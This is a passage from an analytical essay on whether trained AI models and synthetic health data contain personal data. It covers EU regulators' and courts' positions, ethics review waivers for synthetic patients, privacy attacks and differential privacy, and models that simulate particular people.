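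The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Discussion Paper* (2024) argues that large language models contain no personal data. Its example is the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"). Before training, a program splits the sentence into tokens such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then adjusts the model's parameters so that, in some contexts, "Mü" is more likely to be followed by "ller" than by "he", which would make *Mühe* ("effort"). The paper concludes that the model has learned a pattern of the language rather than a fact about Mia Müller.

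The Hamburg regulator contrasted tokens with what the Court of Justice of the EU had treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Unlike a token, each of these points to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. The regulator thought that the learned relationships between tokens don't do so either.

The argument from tokens would also imply that an ordinary text file contains no personal data. Such a file stores "Mia Müller hat gelogen" as a series of numerical codes, none of which is about anyone, but it contains personal data because the codes together reproduce the sentence. The Hamburg regulator answered a similar comparison, with encrypted files, by saying that no key can restore a model's whole training set. This is true, but a model that cannot reproduce the rest of its training set may still return the one sentence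 that matters to Mia Müller.

The regulator also discounted the evidence from extraction. Under the Court's case law, information counts as identifying a person only if someone could make the identification lawfully and without disproportionate time, cost and labour. The regulator thought extraction might fail both tests, because it takes expertise, checking the results requires the original training data, and defeating a developer's safeguards may be illegal in Germany. It noted that the $200 spent on extracting data from ChatGPT covered only the queries, not the skilled work or the nine terabytes of text used for comparison.

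This point was reasonable for a stranger attacking a model trained on the whole web, but it is weaker for a hospital model. The hospital already has the letters needed for comparison, and a neighbour who sees a patient's diagnosis on the screen may believe it without checking. Extraction also doesn't always involve an attack. In 2025, researchers got two commercial chatbots to continue copyrighted books without having to defeat any safeguards.

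The regulator accepted that training on personal data must comply with the GDPR and that the law covers a chatbot's inputs and outputs. If a company's chatbot gives false information about a woman, she can therefore demand a correction. But she has no rights over the model itself, and the company may keep using it even if its developer trained it unlawfully. Storing a copy of the model on the company's server has no significance in data protection law.

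The Hamburg regulator published the paper to stimulate debate, and other German authorities have not simply adopted its position. The federal data protection commissioner, BfDI (2025), opened a consultation on AI models by stating that they can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) took a middle position. It compared the prompt to a key and argued that whether a model's contents identify someone depends on how likely people are to use the right prompt in a given application. On that view, the same parameters could hold personal data in a public chatbot but not in a tool that only sorts invoices.

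### Opinion 28/2024: a test for each model

In September 2024, the Irish privacy regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, whether a finished model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The board answered no in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted that December. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and information can relate to someone even if only software can read it.

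Some models can never count as anonymous, in the board's view, because their purpose is to provide information about people in the training data. Its example was a generative model trained further on recordings of one person so that it can mimic that person's voice. For all other models, regulators have to decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if two things are both insignificantly likely for every person whose data went into it:

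- that somebody extracts that person's data directly from the model, and
- that somebody obtains it through queries, whether deliberately or by accident.

Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Which means are likely depends on the cost and time they take, what other information people have, and how widely the developer has released the model. Regulators also have to consider that the model may reach people the developer never intended. The developer supplies the evidence, and the board expects most models to need a thorough evaluation.

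The requirement that the risk be insignificant for every person is stricter than it may look. Suppose a developer trains a model on 57 million people's records, and the average chance that a person's record comes out is one in a million. If everyone runs the same risk, each person is fairly safe, although the developer should expect about 57 records to come out. But the average would be the same if the records of 57 people were certain to come out and nobody else's could. That model would fail the test, so the average alone can't decide the matter. (The board did not say what number counts as insignificant, so it is unclear whether a uniform risk of one in a million would pass.)

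It is also unclear whether the test covers inferences or only memorized data. The board asked regulators to check that a model's outputs do not "relate to" the people in its training data. Under a literal reading, a hospital model would fail if it correctly predicted that a training patient was depressed, even if it had learned the pattern entirely from other people. Elsewhere the board asked only whether someone could obtain the personal data of people in the training set, which seems closer to a test for memorization. This affects how a developer would prove its case, because a comparison with held-out patients can show that a model has memorized little, but not that its predictions about training patients are wrong or harmless.

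Even so, the board's approach fits the extraction experiments better than Hamburg's does. Models differ so much in what they memorize that a single answer for all of them is bound to be wrong about some. The board's approach also puts the burden on the organisation that can do the testing. A developer who wants to call a model anonymous has to supply the kind of proof that medConfidential found missing for Foresight. (The opinion does not bind the UK, which has its own version of the GDPR.)

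The board also disagreed with Hamburg about unlawfully trained models. If such a model still contains personal data, another organisation that wants to use it must first make an appropriate check that the developer didn't break the law. If the developer keeps using it, regulators decide case by case how far the original breach affects the later use. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, and the earlier breach doesn't count against its later use. This gives developers a reason to remove personal data from their models, but people whose records were used unlawfully may be unable to stop the use of a model that reveals nothing about them.

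### EDPS v SRB: identifiable to whom?

The EDPB asked what "another person" might do with a model. In September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on the related question of whether the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another. The case arose after Banco Popular Español failed in 2017 and the EU's Single Resolution Board (SRB) invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated. The SRB passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, with codes in place of names. Some commenters complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

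The Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) summarises three findings. Coded data is not always personal data for everyone, because coding may effectively prevent a recipient from identifying the people concerned. But the SRB's duty to inform the commenters depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected the comments, not on whether Deloitte could. A personal opinion relates to the person who holds it, and there is no need to examine its content, purpose or effects to establish this. The Court set aside a lower court's judgment in the SRB's favour and sent the case back. The ruling interpreted the privacy law for EU institutions, but according to Sidley's *EU Court of Justice Issues Landmark Judgment on Concept of “Personal Data”* (2025), the same reading applies under the GDPR.

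The case did not involve AI, but its reasoning also applies to models. Suppose a hospital trains a model on coded medical histories and gives a copy to a university that has no access to the original records. If the university can't realistically tell whose history an output resembles, the model may be anonymous for the university while remaining personal data for the hospital. If the hospital instead trained the model on letters, and the model returns a patient's name and address, the university can identify the patient without the hospital's records, and the ruling would do little to help it.

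In either case, the university's inability to identify patients would not excuse the hospital from telling them about the university. The doctors raised a similar concern about what patients had been told before Foresight. The finding on opinions matters for models trained on web forums. Under the Common Rule, a post complaining about a landlord is information about the landlord, but less clearly about the tenant who wrote it. Under the Court's reasoning, the tenant's opinion also relates to the tenant.

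### Proposals to change the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing this relative view of identifiability into the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, information would be personal data for an organisation only if that organisation could identify the person by means reasonably available to it. As Jones Day's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) explains, a later recipient's ability to identify the person would not make the data personal for the current holder. This would be a considerable change for trained models, because a developer that could not identify anyone could treat its model as anonymous even if it was about to give the model to someone who could. The EDPB's test, by contrast, takes account of what other people are likely to do.

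The Commission also proposed an exemption for health data and other sensitive data that remains in an AI system or model, covering both the development and the operation of models. If models never held such data, the exemption would be largely unnecessary for operating them, so the proposal fits poorly with the Hamburg thesis.

The governments of the member states rejected the new definition, and a draft from February 2026 removed it entirely, as described in IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents those governments, agreed its negotiating position. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the Council would keep the existing definition, add standards for coding data, and make AI training easier. In *AI* (2026), the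 privacy campaign group noyb called the AI provisions "digital expropriation". The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the law has not changed. The governments appear willing to relax the rules on using people's data for training while leaving open whether the resulting model is personal data.

### Two copyright rulings

Courts have faced a similar question in copyright law, which is whether a model's parameters are a copy of a work. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, against OpenAI. ChatGPT had returned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that the parameters contained the lyrics and that this was legally a reproduction, even though the lyrics were stored only as probabilities. German law allows people to copy works to analyse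 them by computer, but the court held that this exception did not cover memorization, because retaining the lyrics went beyond analysing them. A week earlier, in Getty Images v Stability AI, the High Court in London had ruled that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because it did not store or reproduce them.

The two rulings differ in law and in what the claimants set out to prove. GEMA showed that the model could return particular lyrics. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it in the UK would have infringed copyright, but did not argue that the parameters contained its photographs. A photographer whose picture researchers had extracted from Stable Diffusion could make a stronger case. Neither ruling was final when issued. OpenAI could appeal, and in December 2025 the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal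 on this point. Copyright protects the wording of a text, not the facts in it, so a model that revealed a patient's diagnosis in new words might not infringe anyone's copyright.

### Using the data after the analysis is over

When investigators publish a table that identifies nobody, readers who use it are not using the patients' records. But if a trained model is itself the patients' data, the use of those data continues for as long as somebody has the model. The table below applies three of the positions to what a research team might do after training.

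| Act after training | NIH, for controlled-access genomes | Hamburg, for language models | EDPB, if the model is not anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the model | Forbidden once the project closes | Not processing of personal data | Processing, which needs a legal basis |
| Giving someone a copy | Only to collaborators who are approved users | The model contains no personal data to pass on | Processing; the recipient must check how the developer trained the model |
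| Prompting the model | Allowed within the approved project | The GDPR covers personal data in prompts and outputs | The GDPR covers the model as well as prompts and outputs |

None of these bodies treated training as an intervention. NIH allows training to continue but restricts sharing and keeping the model. Investigators can therefore have duties to the people whose data they analysed, even if the project is only ever an analysis.

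These duties are hard to fit into a review system that decides before the research starts. A US ethics board or its staff can declare a project exempt on the day the investigators apply. If the model is found two years later to reproduce a patient's letter, the exemption form won't show who holds copies or who should withdraw them. If a patient asks for deletion, granting the request may mean retraining the model. Consent given at the start may not help much either. *Regulating genome language models* lists as one challenge that a generative model's inferences from someone's genome can go beyond what that person agreed to.

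Investigators could manage some of this before training begins by naming the person responsible for the model, setting a date to delete or review it, and agreeing to test it again before anyone outside the institution receives a copy. A review date matters because a model that resists today's extraction methods may not resist later ones. Mourby, Yasmine and colleagues, in *Health Data Privacy*, describe an Oxford workshop in May 2026 where participants proposed letting UK research ethics committees judge both whether data processing is lawful and whether the research is ethical, partly on the example of Norway. A committee with that power could ask who will hold the model and on what legal basis, as well as whether the team may train it.

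These duties could also be applied too widely. An ordinary regression also comes from people's records, and requiring hospitals to delete every such formula would destroy useful medical knowledge while protecting nobody. The duties are justified where a model can reveal information about the people it was trained on, or where nobody has yet checked whether it can. NIH's blanket rule is easier to defend as a precaution for genomes, which people can't change after a leak, than as a permanent rule for all medical models.

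## Synthetic patients made without ethics review

A hospital that won't share its records or its model can still share what the model produces. In September 2025, *Nature* reported in "AI-generated medical data can sidestep usual ethics review, universities say" that medical centres in Canada, the United States and Italy let researchers study AI-generated patients without an ethics board's approval. The usual reason is that artificial patients are not people, so research on them has no human subjects. This is a good argument about research on the artificial patients, but the models that produce them learn from real people's records.

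### Washington University's platform

Washington University in St. Louis installed software from the Israeli company MDClone in 2018. (The University of Washington, which now reviews some AI research on de-identified data, is a different institution in Seattle.) The platform uses records dating back to 2010, including diagnoses, laboratory results, medication orders and social history.

*Spot the difference* (Foraker, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes how the software works. A researcher specifies a group of patients, such as men who died after a diagnosis of prostate cancer before the age of 50, and chooses which facts about them to include. The software collects the matching real records, fits statistical models to groups of similar patients, and draws synthetic patients from these models. The researcher downloads the synthetic patients and never sees the real records. The method learns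 from people's records to produce new ones, though it is not the kind of neural network behind chatbots.

The team, which included MDClone staff, ran three studies on both real and synthetic patients and reached the same conclusions each time. For example, a model for predicting sepsis had an AUROC of 0.887 on real patients when trained on real records and 0.892 when trained on synthetic ones. Some details differed. In a study of injured children, the synthetic data had 401 patients instead of 410, and the longest stay in intensive care was 34 days instead of 73, because the software leaves out extreme cases to protect privacy.

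The university says the synthetic data contain no protected health information (HIPAA's term for identifiable health information), so using them "is not classified as human subject research". That follows only if nobody can learn about a real patient from the synthetic data. Foraker and colleagues tested how useful the data were but did not try to recover anyone's information from them.

They argued instead that data sets made in this way share no "mutual information" with the original records, which would rule out re-identification. Mutual information measures how much you can learn about one thing from another. If it were zero, the synthetic patients could not show how common chlamydia is in each St. Louis zip code, which was one of the three uses the team tested. Useful synthetic data must carry information about the real patients as a group, so the risk of re-identification depends on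 how much it carries about each patient.

The university does require researchers to complete training and sign an agreement to use the data responsibly and only for science, according to *Synthetic data mimics real health-care data without patient-privacy concerns* (Strait, 2021). Anyone who wants to download the original records still needs the ethics board's approval.

### Reasons given in Canada and Italy

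The Ottawa Hospital's *FAQ* describes the output of the same software as "made-up data about made-up people". CHEO Research Ethics Board's *Research Ethics Guidance* (2025), from a children's hospital in Ottawa, applies Canada's national ethics policy. Under that policy, research that relies only on "anonymous" information needs no review, but only if the work does not generate identifiable information.

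Anonymous information, such as responses to an anonymous survey, never had identifiers, while "anonymized" information had identifiers that were permanently removed. The Secretariat on Responsible Conduct of Research, in *Reflecting on the TCPS definitions of “anonymous” and “anonymized”* (2024), explains that researchers can't treat anonymized information as anonymous, and that reusing it generally requires review. A synthetic patient never had a name, which suggests that the record is anonymous, but its contents derive from patients who did have names, which makes it look more like anonymized information. The definitions do not mention generated records, so a Canadian ethics board could defend either reading.

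The Italian research hospital Humanitas has been developing synthetic data since 2021, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Personalised medicine*. In one study, it is comparing two surgical techniques for rectal cancer in a "virtual" randomised trial of 1,302 artificial patients. Humanitas' public notice, *Informazioni generali sul progetto di ricerca* (2025), says the hospital may use the real patients' records because Italian law lets research hospitals of its type reuse care records for research without asking for consent. This reason concerns the real patients, unlike those from St. Louis and Ottawa.

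Italy appears to have since loosened its rules further. The commentary *Italy's new AI law* reports that some health AI projects no longer need an ethics committee's approval and can start 30 days after notifying the data protection authority, unless the authority objects.

### Training, releasing and studying

A project with synthetic patients involves training a generator on real records, releasing the synthetic records, and studying them. Different people may carry out these steps, and the Common Rule applies to each step differently.

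| Act | Are the real patients human subjects? | How it can expose them |
|---|---|---|
| Training the generator | Yes, if the investigator can readily identify them, though the work may be exempt | The generator may memorize their records |
| Releasing synthetic records | Only if the records contain identifiable private information | Recipients may learn something about them |
| Studying synthetic records | No, if the records identify nobody | Hardly at all, unless the researcher tries to re-identify someone |

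The waivers cover the study, but the real patients are exposed mainly through training and release, which happen before a researcher opens the file.

Ethics boards have not treated the training of generative models consistently. CHEO's board reviewed and approved the work behind *Creating High-Quality Synthetic Health Data*, which built a generator. The US study *Synthesize high-dimensional longitudinal electronic health records via hierarchical autoregressive language model* also trained one but was found exempt under exemption 4.

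MDClone fits new models to real records for each query, so training and study happen almost together. A student who downloads a set of synthetic patients has in effect started a small training run. In explaining the waiver, the university considers only the synthetic data that the software produces.

Release is the hardest of the three to classify, because the Common Rule's definition of a human subject doesn't mention releasing information. If a synthetic record revealed a real patient, that patient would arguably become a human subject. SACHRP had a similar problem in mind when it wrote about "virtual subjects". But nobody would know that a record revealed a patient unless somebody had tested the records.

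### What a synthetic record can disclose

The most obvious danger is that a generator will nearly copy a patient's record. If it changes only the age by a year, releasing the result is much like releasing the original. But counting matches is an unreliable test. In *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), a generator trained on 9,000 records reproduced none of them exactly, but nine of its synthetic records matched real ones excluded from its training data, so a match can be a coincidence. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) also notes critics' argument that looking for exact and near matches underestimates the risk.

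In membership inference, an attacker who already knows a lot about someone tries to find out whether that person's record was in the training data. According to *Finding Connections* (2026), generators often produce unusually many synthetic records, or unusually similar ones, close to a record they were trained on. An attacker can look for such clusters.

Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that detecting that someone is in a dataset does not by itself harm their privacy. Learning that a neighbour once visited a large hospital, for example, reveals little. But the St. Louis chlamydia data came only from patients who had tested positive, so anyone who could show that a neighbour was in the data would also learn the diagnosis.

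Recent measurements are mostly reassuring. The energy-driven generator's developers ran several membership attacks on 993 people whose records it had used and 993 whose records it had not. The attacks had an average AUROC of 0.498, no better than guessing. They scored a perfect 1 when the developers released plain copies of the training records, so the attacks can detect a serious leak. *PSyGenTAB* (2026) reports a membership inference score of 0.56 for synthetic diabetes records and describes this as robust, but cautions that more faithful synthetic data can preserve traces of individual records.

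These results apply only to the data and attacks in each study. In stronger attacks, the attacker trains many extra generators, called "shadow" models, some with a given person's record and some without, and learns to tell their outputs apart. This takes too much computation for a hospital or company that releases new data every week from billions of records, so routine checks tend to use weaker attacks.

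Privacy also depends on what the attacker can access. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (2026) concludes that such models preserve privacy, but it doesn't consider attackers who can inspect the parameters. A hospital could cite such a result to support releasing synthetic records, but not to support releasing the generator.

In attribute inference, an attacker who knows some facts about a person uses the synthetic data to guess another fact. Suppose a woman knows that her neighbour is 58, lives in a certain zip code and had knee surgery last year. If all six synthetic patients who fit this description have hepatitis C, she may conclude that he has it too. She could be right even if the generator was never trained on his record. To measure the leak, a hospital therefore has to compare how accurate such guesses are for people in the training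 data and for people left out of it, as researchers have done with health-record models.

### A limit on what one person's record can change

Tests can only show that particular attacks failed. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from one person's inclusion in the data, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and outside information.

Let D be a set of patient records and D′ the same set with one patient added or removed. Let M be the whole procedure that trains the generator and produces the synthetic records, including its random choices. M is differentially private if, for every such pair D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

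P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The left side is the probability that the output falls in S when the procedure uses D. The inequality keeps this probability from being much higher than it would be with D′. ε (epsilon) sets how much higher it can be, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. δ (delta) allows a small additional difference. Developers choose a tiny value for δ, and the example below sets it to zero.

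Suppose that certain synthetic data sets would lead an insurer to raise a patient's premium, and that the hospital has a 10% chance of producing one of them if it leaves her record out. With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including her record can raise the chance to at most 11.1%. With ε = 5, e^ε is about 148, and 148 times 10% is more than 100%, so the limit has to come from applying the inequality to the harmless data sets. Their probability is 90% without her record and cannot fall below 90% divided by 148, or about 0.6%, with it. The chance of a harmful data set could therefore rise from 10% to as much as 99.4%.

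The same arithmetic limits membership inference. An attacker who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a patient is in the data can become at most 52.5% confident of it when ε = 0.1, but up to 99.3% confident when ε = 5. These are worst cases, and a generator with ε = 5 may leak very little in practice, but the guarantee is too weak to show this, so the evidence has to come from tests.

Foraker and colleagues present MDClone's method as an alternative to differential privacy. They object that nobody knows the right amount of noise to add, and that repeated queries can weaken the protection. Both points are fair, but differential privacy at least lets a hospital track the privacy loss. If a hospital trains ten generators on the same patients with ε = 0.1 each, the combined ε is at most 1. A platform that fits new models for every query also reuses the same patients' records, and without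 such accounting it is hard to know how much all the downloads together reveal.

### The smoker and the insurer

Differential privacy does not stop people from drawing conclusions that they would have drawn without a given person's data. In the standard example, a study finds that smoking causes lung cancer, and an insurer that knows a participant smokes raises that person's premium. The premium would have risen even if the smoker had refused to take part, because data from thousands of other participants would have led the researchers to the same finding.

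Differential privacy deliberately allows this. A method that hid the connection between smoking and cancer would keep smokers' premiums from rising, but it would also make medical research pointless. Synthetic data have the same limitation, because a good synthetic data set also preserves the connection.

The insurer may also be wrong about the individual. *Synthetic Health Data* (Susser, Schiff and colleagues, 2024) describes a life insurer that raises someone's rates because it mistakenly thinks they resemble people who developed dangerous conditions. A law on what insurers may consider could help, as could more care over which group statistics a hospital releases.

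### The case for waiving review

The waivers save a lot of time. In MDClone's *Q&A with Dr. Johnathan Mack*, Mack, a doctor at the Ottawa Hospital, describes using synthetic data to find groups of patients with anaemia before surgery whom the hospital could try to help. He got the data in four to six weeks, without going to the ethics board, and estimates that the project would otherwise have taken four to six months. The Q&A is from the vendor's website, but the delay is plausible. Foraker said in Healthcare Innovation's *Washington University Informatics Researchers Describe Value of Synthetic Data* that students in St. Louis can finish a project within a single course because they don't have to wait for approval.

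Synthetic data also make it easier for hospitals to work together, because fewer people need to handle the real records. InformationWeek's *How Synthetic Data Accelerates Coronavirus Research* describes researchers who could start their analysis as soon as they had watched a training video and signed an agreement.

The strongest argument for waiving review is that requiring it would give researchers a reason to use riskier data instead. In the US, they can often study de-identified records without ethics review, and each of those records describes a real patient. UCLH, a London hospital trust, believes that releasing synthetic data protects confidentiality better than releasing anonymised data.

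The case is weaker when researchers rely on synthetic data for final results. In 2021, Foraker encouraged users to run their own validation studies and said that synthetic data might not match the original data in every scenario. But Foraker also said in a webinar that the team had published some results from synthetic data alone, because earlier comparisons had been close enough for at least some kinds of analysis. Readers of those papers have to trust that the new analyses are of those kinds.

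### What the critics object to

Susser and colleagues cite research in which common generators of synthetic data imitated some sociodemographic groups less accurately than others, and note that the noise in differential privacy can reduce accuracy more for minorities. Leaving out extreme cases protects the child who spent 73 days in intensive care, but it also means that researchers who use the synthetic data can't learn anything from that child's illness.

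*Synthetic data in medical imaging within the EHDS* notes that many of the real patients may never have consented to having their data used to generate synthetic records, or later for commercial purposes. Hendricks-Sturrup and Emmott (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation Using Generative AI to Support Biomedical Innovation*, ask whether patients should get the chance to consent. They found no settled best practice for ethics boards and suggest that institutions decide case by case. They add that synthetic data do not prevent discrimination against whole groups.

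Most of these objections concern how hospitals make and release the data, so abolishing the waiver for studies would do little to address them. A board that reviews a student's analysis of artificial patients can't tell from the application what the generator has memorized. Susser and colleagues themselves doubt that reviewing synthetic data is a wise use of boards' time, and find it unclear whether creating or using such data counts as human subjects research.

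Examining the generator once, before anyone receives its output, would make more sense. An Australian draft, SynD's *Synthetic Health Data Governance Framework* (2026), proposes something close to this. A hospital would first have to establish that it may lawfully use the real records to make synthetic ones, then assess the risk of re-identification before giving anyone access. If the risk is very low, researchers would not need an ethics committee to waive consent, though they would still have to follow their institution's ethics procedures. UCLH likewise wants the release process to match the measured risk.

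The Australian draft requires each request for synthetic data to go through all the steps. That is manageable for a hospital that releases a few data sets a year, but hard for a platform that makes a new one in minutes. Its operators could automate some of the tests, limit how often people query small groups of patients, and ask an ethics board to approve those limits in advance.

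## Models built to stand in for a particular person

Foresight's developers trained their model on about 57 million people's records and had no interest in any one of them. Other developers want a model that answers, writes, looks or speaks as one particular person would. We call such a model a simulated person, though researchers also use the terms "digital twin" and "digital duplicate".

A developer can simulate a person by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on that person's emails, photographs or recordings. Every example comes from the same person, so the effects add up, whereas one chart among thousands usually has little effect on a hospital's model. Unlike a hospital, which tries to prevent this, the developer wants the model to retain what is peculiar to one person. For this reason, the European Data Protection Board holds that a model built to mimic one person's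 voice can never count as anonymous.

The other way needs no training. The developer puts the person's material in the prompt and instructs the model to answer as that person. The model's parameters don't change, so deleting the material also deletes the simulated person. A model fine-tuned on one person is also simple to delete if nobody has copied it, because the developer doesn't have to separate that person's influence from anyone else's.

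### A thousand long interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) mainly used prompts to simulate 1,052 American adults. A recruitment firm found the participants through an online panel, with quotas for age, race, region, party and other characteristics. Each participant talked for about two hours with a voice interviewer that they knew was an AI. It asked 99 scripted questions, beginning with a request for the participant's life story, and about 80 follow-up questions of its own. The participants then filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. They earned $60 for the first round and $30 for the second, plus a small bonus from the games.

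The researchers worked with Stanford University's ethics board for more than six months on the consent procedure. They told participants that the models would try to "simulate how [they] might behave in specific situations", that removing names could not guarantee anonymity, and that future models might infer more from the same interview. Participants can withdraw at any time, and for 25 years after the study the team will try to honour requests to remove data. Removing a participant's data is simple for the prompted simulations, but the team also fine-tuned a model on many participants' interviews and answers, and would have to retrain that model to remove one person's data.

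Other academics can apply for the survey answers, with names removed, and for the simulations' answers. The team has not released the interviews or the simulated people built from them. The consent terms allow only academic research, a limit that matters more now that three of the researchers have founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour.

People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers compared the simulations' accuracy with the participants' consistency. They used questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes, and did not give any simulation the answers it had to predict.

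| Method of prediction | Share matching the participant's first answer |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Giving everyone the most common answer takes no knowledge of the individual, so it is a natural baseline. The participants' own consistency is 20.2 points above that baseline. The simulation built from interviews and surveys covers 13.5 of those points, about two-thirds, while the simulation built from demographic facts covers about a twentieth.

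The widely quoted figure of 85% comes from the study's 2024 version, which used an older model. It is the simulations' accuracy divided by the participants' consistency, not the percentage of answers that were right. By the same calculation, the latest simulations score 92%, but giving everyone the most common answer would score 75%.

### How well simulations capture the individual

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test. They invited people who had earlier answered more than 500 questions to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects such as luxury goods, privacy and hiring algorithms. They compared the participants' answers with their simulations' answers on 164 outcomes. Their accuracy measure gives credit for near misses. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the simulation answers 6, the accuracy is 83%.

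The simulations averaged 74.8% accuracy. Random answers scored 62.9%, a model told nothing about the person scored 73.4%, and a model told only 14 demographic facts scored 74.6%. The hundreds of other answers therefore barely improved accuracy. They helped somewhat in predicting who would answer higher or lower than others. The average correlation between people and their simulations was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the demographic version, but 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

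The questions probably account for part of the difference from Park's results. Park's interviews covered largely the same topics as the survey. They directly answered about one in ten of its questions and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. On the economic games, where people's accounts of themselves were less useful, the simulations did no better than predicting the average choice.

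Park's team also repeated one of Peng's checks with a newer model. The simulation built from interviews and surveys agreed with the person it simulated 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. The demographic simulation agreed with the person 61% of the time and with the generic one 75% of the time. So the richer simulations do capture something specific to the person, at least on familiar subjects.

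A model can have a low average error without capturing what distinguishes the person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that many models predicted personality scores with a low average error by staying close to what is typical of people in general. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) warns that a simulation can produce plausible answers without preserving the individual's own. Anyone relying on a simulated person's answer therefore needs to know how accurate the simulation is on that kind of question, compared with a guess that ignores the person.

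### What to call a question put to a simulated person

Interviewing the participants was clearly interaction. The five experiments, which randomly assigned them to different conditions, were interventions. The later questions are harder to classify.

Suppose a researcher asks one of the simulated people whether she has thought of leaving her husband. The real woman doesn't hear the question and nothing around her changes, so this is neither interaction nor intervention. But the answer is a claim about her private life. If the researcher can readily identify her, they have arguably generated identifiable private information, and the question is a new analysis of a human subject. If not, she is close to being one of SACHRP's "virtual subjects", and the Common Rule doesn't apply. The rule doesn't specify whether a wrong answer counts as information about her, though it could do as much harm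 as a correct one.

The participant also can't refuse questions put to her simulation. Park's AI interviewer had instructions not to press anyone who explicitly declined to answer for privacy reasons, but a researcher can put the same question to the simulation, which may infer the answer from something she said on another topic.

Park's participants agreed in general terms to such questions, but people whose data already exist may not have. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes building simulated people from existing panel surveys, and notes that market research firms hold similar data and that companies collect it through loyalty programmes. Because nobody needs to contact the people simulated, a US team could find that this work is exempt or outside the rule.

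Some studies combine people's own answers with a model's predictions. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), a model filled in part of a survey for each crowdworker. If the model gave its predicted answer a probability above 75%, the system accepted that answer. Otherwise, the worker answered. The model handled about half the questions and was off by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale. Anyone who reuses such data has to know which answers involved communication with a person and which were predictions.

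Researchers can also question a simulation to prepare an intervention. A team studying persuasion could try twenty letters on a simulated donor and send the real donor the one that worked best. Trying out the letters is analysis, but sending one to see how the donor responds is an intervention.

### Predicting what a patient would want

A simulated patient's answer could affect whether the real patient lives. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman who is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding six months after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted. Doctors usually ask relatives to choose as the patient would have chosen. But in studies where the best treatment was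 unclear, relatives predicted patients' choices only slightly better than chance.

An earlier proposal was to predict S's choice from a survey of people of similar age, sex and background. Critics objected that this would ignore her own values. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed fine-tuning a language model on material by or about S, such as emails, blog posts, medical records and questionnaires about treatment. Developers could train on the medical material more times to give it more influence. The model would predict which treatment she would want, how certain she would be, and how much say she would want her family to have.

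Ideally, S would have agreed to this while she still could. For patients who did not, Earp and colleagues list four options: ask relatives for consent, use only public material, go ahead without consent, or do not build the model. They do not favor any of these, but say the choice should at first follow existing law and ethical standards. Even with S's consent, a problem would remain, because her emails also contain information about the people she wrote to.

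Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that the predictor fails whether or not S left relevant evidence. If she once wrote to her sister that she would never want tube feeding, the family should read that message. They can see when she wrote it and judge whether she was joking, whereas fine-tuning loses such details. If she wrote nothing relevant, the model will use patterns from other people, expressed in S's style, and her family may mistake the result for her own view. Marchegiani would build a search tool that finds relevant passages and shows them word for word.

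This is a convincing reason to show families the evidence, but it overlooks cases where the evidence is indirect. S may never have mentioned tube feeding but have written often about her faith, her independence and her grandmother's last months. Together, these messages may suggest an answer that can't be found in any one of them. In Park's interviews, indirect evidence was about four times as common as a stated answer. A search tool could find S's messages, but someone would still have to infer her wishes from them, and relatives often get this wrong.

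In 2026, the predictor's proponents answered all the published criticism they knew of. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, point to a prototype that used other machine-learning methods and was right up to 70.6% of the time, which its developers consider as good as or better than typical estimates for relatives. (Two of those developers had earlier criticised the proposal.)

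Earp and colleagues also suggest that 85% accuracy, as in Park's study, would be much better than most relatives achieve. Marchegiani rightly objects that Park's simulations had the interview in the prompt and were not fine-tuned on it. But both Marchegiani and Earp and colleagues treat 85% as the share of correct answers, which was actually just under 70%, and the answers were to survey questions, not choices about treatment.

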